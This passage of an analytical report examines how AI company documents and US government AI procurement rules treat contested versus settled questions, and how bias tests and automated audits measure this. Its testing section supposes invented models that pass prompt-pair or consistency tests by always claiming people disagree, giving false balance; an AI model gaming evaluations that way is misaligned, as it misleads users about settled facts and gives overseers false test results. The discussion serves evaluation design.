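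The clause also requires that a model's default answers do not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". An accurate answer about the shape of the Earth disadvantages the flat-Earth viewpoint. The truth-seeking duty presumably protects that answer, but the clause has no rule for when the two duties conflict.

The enforcement terms are much more specific. Contractors must recheck compliance every year and test for bias, using pairs of prompts and ambiguous prompts where feasible. If the department reasonably determines that a contractor has materially failed to comply, it can demand a plan to fix the problem. If the contractor doesn't fix it, the department can withhold payment, suspend features or end the contract. The department therefore decides whether the model handled a contested question wrongly, but only after the model has answered it.

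The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing contracts that many agencies use, spent most of 2026 working on its own contract clause. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes a March draft that made the two principles a contract term. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the June draft required contractors to ensure compliance, where the earlier draft had required only "commercial efforts to ensure" it. A vendor would find that hard to promise without knowing which questions the government considers contested.

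In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of the revised draft, including the unbiased AI principles. The agency then issued a clause with some of the changes industry groups had requested. The clause was due to take effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

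The table compares the two companies' documents and the memorandum on the six points of a full specification. These documents lack a reward formula, which is unsurprising because they are rules for behavior. Their lack of a threshold is more serious because it leaves unclear when the rules for disputed questions apply.

| | Claude's constitution | Model Spec | M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the label | Claude, in each conversation | The model, except where OpenAI has decided in advance | Not stated |
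| Scale | Consensus or no consensus | Degrees of acceptance and evidence | Whether reliable information is incomplete or contradictory |
| Threshold for "settled" | None | None | None |
| Reward formula | None | None, but it ranks five outcomes | None |
| Disputed items | Give several perspectives | Give the strongest arguments for each position | Acknowledge uncertainty |
| Revision of labels | Anthropic expects to revise the document, but has no rule for individual questions | OpenAI updates the document, but has no rule for individual questions | None |

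### Testing where a model draws the line

A prompt-pair test gives a model two versions of a request, one from each side of an issue, and compares the responses. If the test rewards equal treatment, its result depends heavily on which issues it includes. The table shows how three invented models would do on a settled question (whether the Earth is flat) and an open one (whether 16-year-olds should vote).

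| What the model does | Settled question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the state of the debate accurately | Fails | Passes |
| Always says that people disagree | Passes | Passes |
| Always supports one side | Fails | Fails |

The second model gets the best result, although it gives false balance about the Earth. A tester could prevent this by including only open questions, but would first have to decide which questions are open.

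A consistency test avoids some of this difficulty. According to the Model Spec, the facts in a response to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases it. That rule makes sense whether or not the evidence is settled. Koneru and colleagues found that some models do badly on such tests when users dispute the experts' confidence levels. However, a model would pass if it reported every question as disputed.

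OpenAI also tests its models against the Model Spec, using a suite it introduced in March 2026 (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The suite covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, though a small part of this comes from judging older models by newer rules. A few examples can show whether a model answers a question about tall people and sports directly, but not which of thousands of scientific claims it treats as contested.

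An auditor could look for that line by trying many topics, but might see patterns that aren't real. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested automated methods for finding patterns in a model's behavior. One of its five tasks was to find when a model answers without hedging words. When methods relied on a language model's judgment, roughly 40% to 95% of the patterns they reported were probably false. If such a method listed 20 topics on which a model rarely hedges, at least eight would be wrong on average.

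To fix this, the researchers require stronger evidence as the number of suspected patterns grows. The auditor tests each pattern by giving the model new prompts, then converts the results into a score that would average at most 1 if the pattern weren't real. With 20 patterns and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the basic rule accepts a single pattern only if it scores at least 200 (20 ÷ 0.1). It accepts five patterns if each scores at least 40 (200 ÷ 5).

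Adding this rule lowered the false discovery rates to about the target but cut the number of real patterns found by an average of 36%. A refined method, DISCO, found more real patterns under the same limit on false ones. These figures average over all five tasks, three of which involved images, so the methods may do better or worse at finding unhedged answers. An unhedged answer also isn't necessarily a mistake, since "the Earth is round" needs no hedge.

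### Judgment or a fixed line

Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, because rules often fail in unforeseen situations. A list of contested questions would have gaps from the start, and a large trial could suddenly make an entry out of date.

Askell and colleagues also argue that training on a narrow rule can change a model's behavior more broadly. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, it might learn to put protecting itself above meeting the person's needs. A rule of always presenting both sides could plausibly have the same effect.

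OpenAI argues for writing rules down because a public rule lets people tell whether a behavior is intended or a mistake, and because the company has to make any change to the rule explicit. It also argues that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs between values a model should make. This second argument is stronger for moral questions than for factual ones, where a capable model might judge the evidence better than the people who wrote the rule.

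Anthropic's conditions for using rules fit contested questions fairly well. Askell and colleagues favor rules when errors are seriously harmful, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Errors about medical evidence can be seriously harmful, and results from Polzak and colleagues suggest that models' judgment of it isn't yet robust. People who want to manufacture a controversy may also find it easier to influence a model that has no fixed standard for what counts as controversial.

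A company could set the procedure for contested questions in advance and leave the answers open. It would publish which sources count, how much agreement makes a claim settled and how to appeal, and the model would apply those rules to each question. A user who disagreed with an answer could point to the step that the model got wrong. Whoever chose the sources would still have a good deal of power, but outsiders could see and criticize the choice.

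This procedure would work only for factual claims. Questions of value would need a separate rule, such as a decision by a representative panel.
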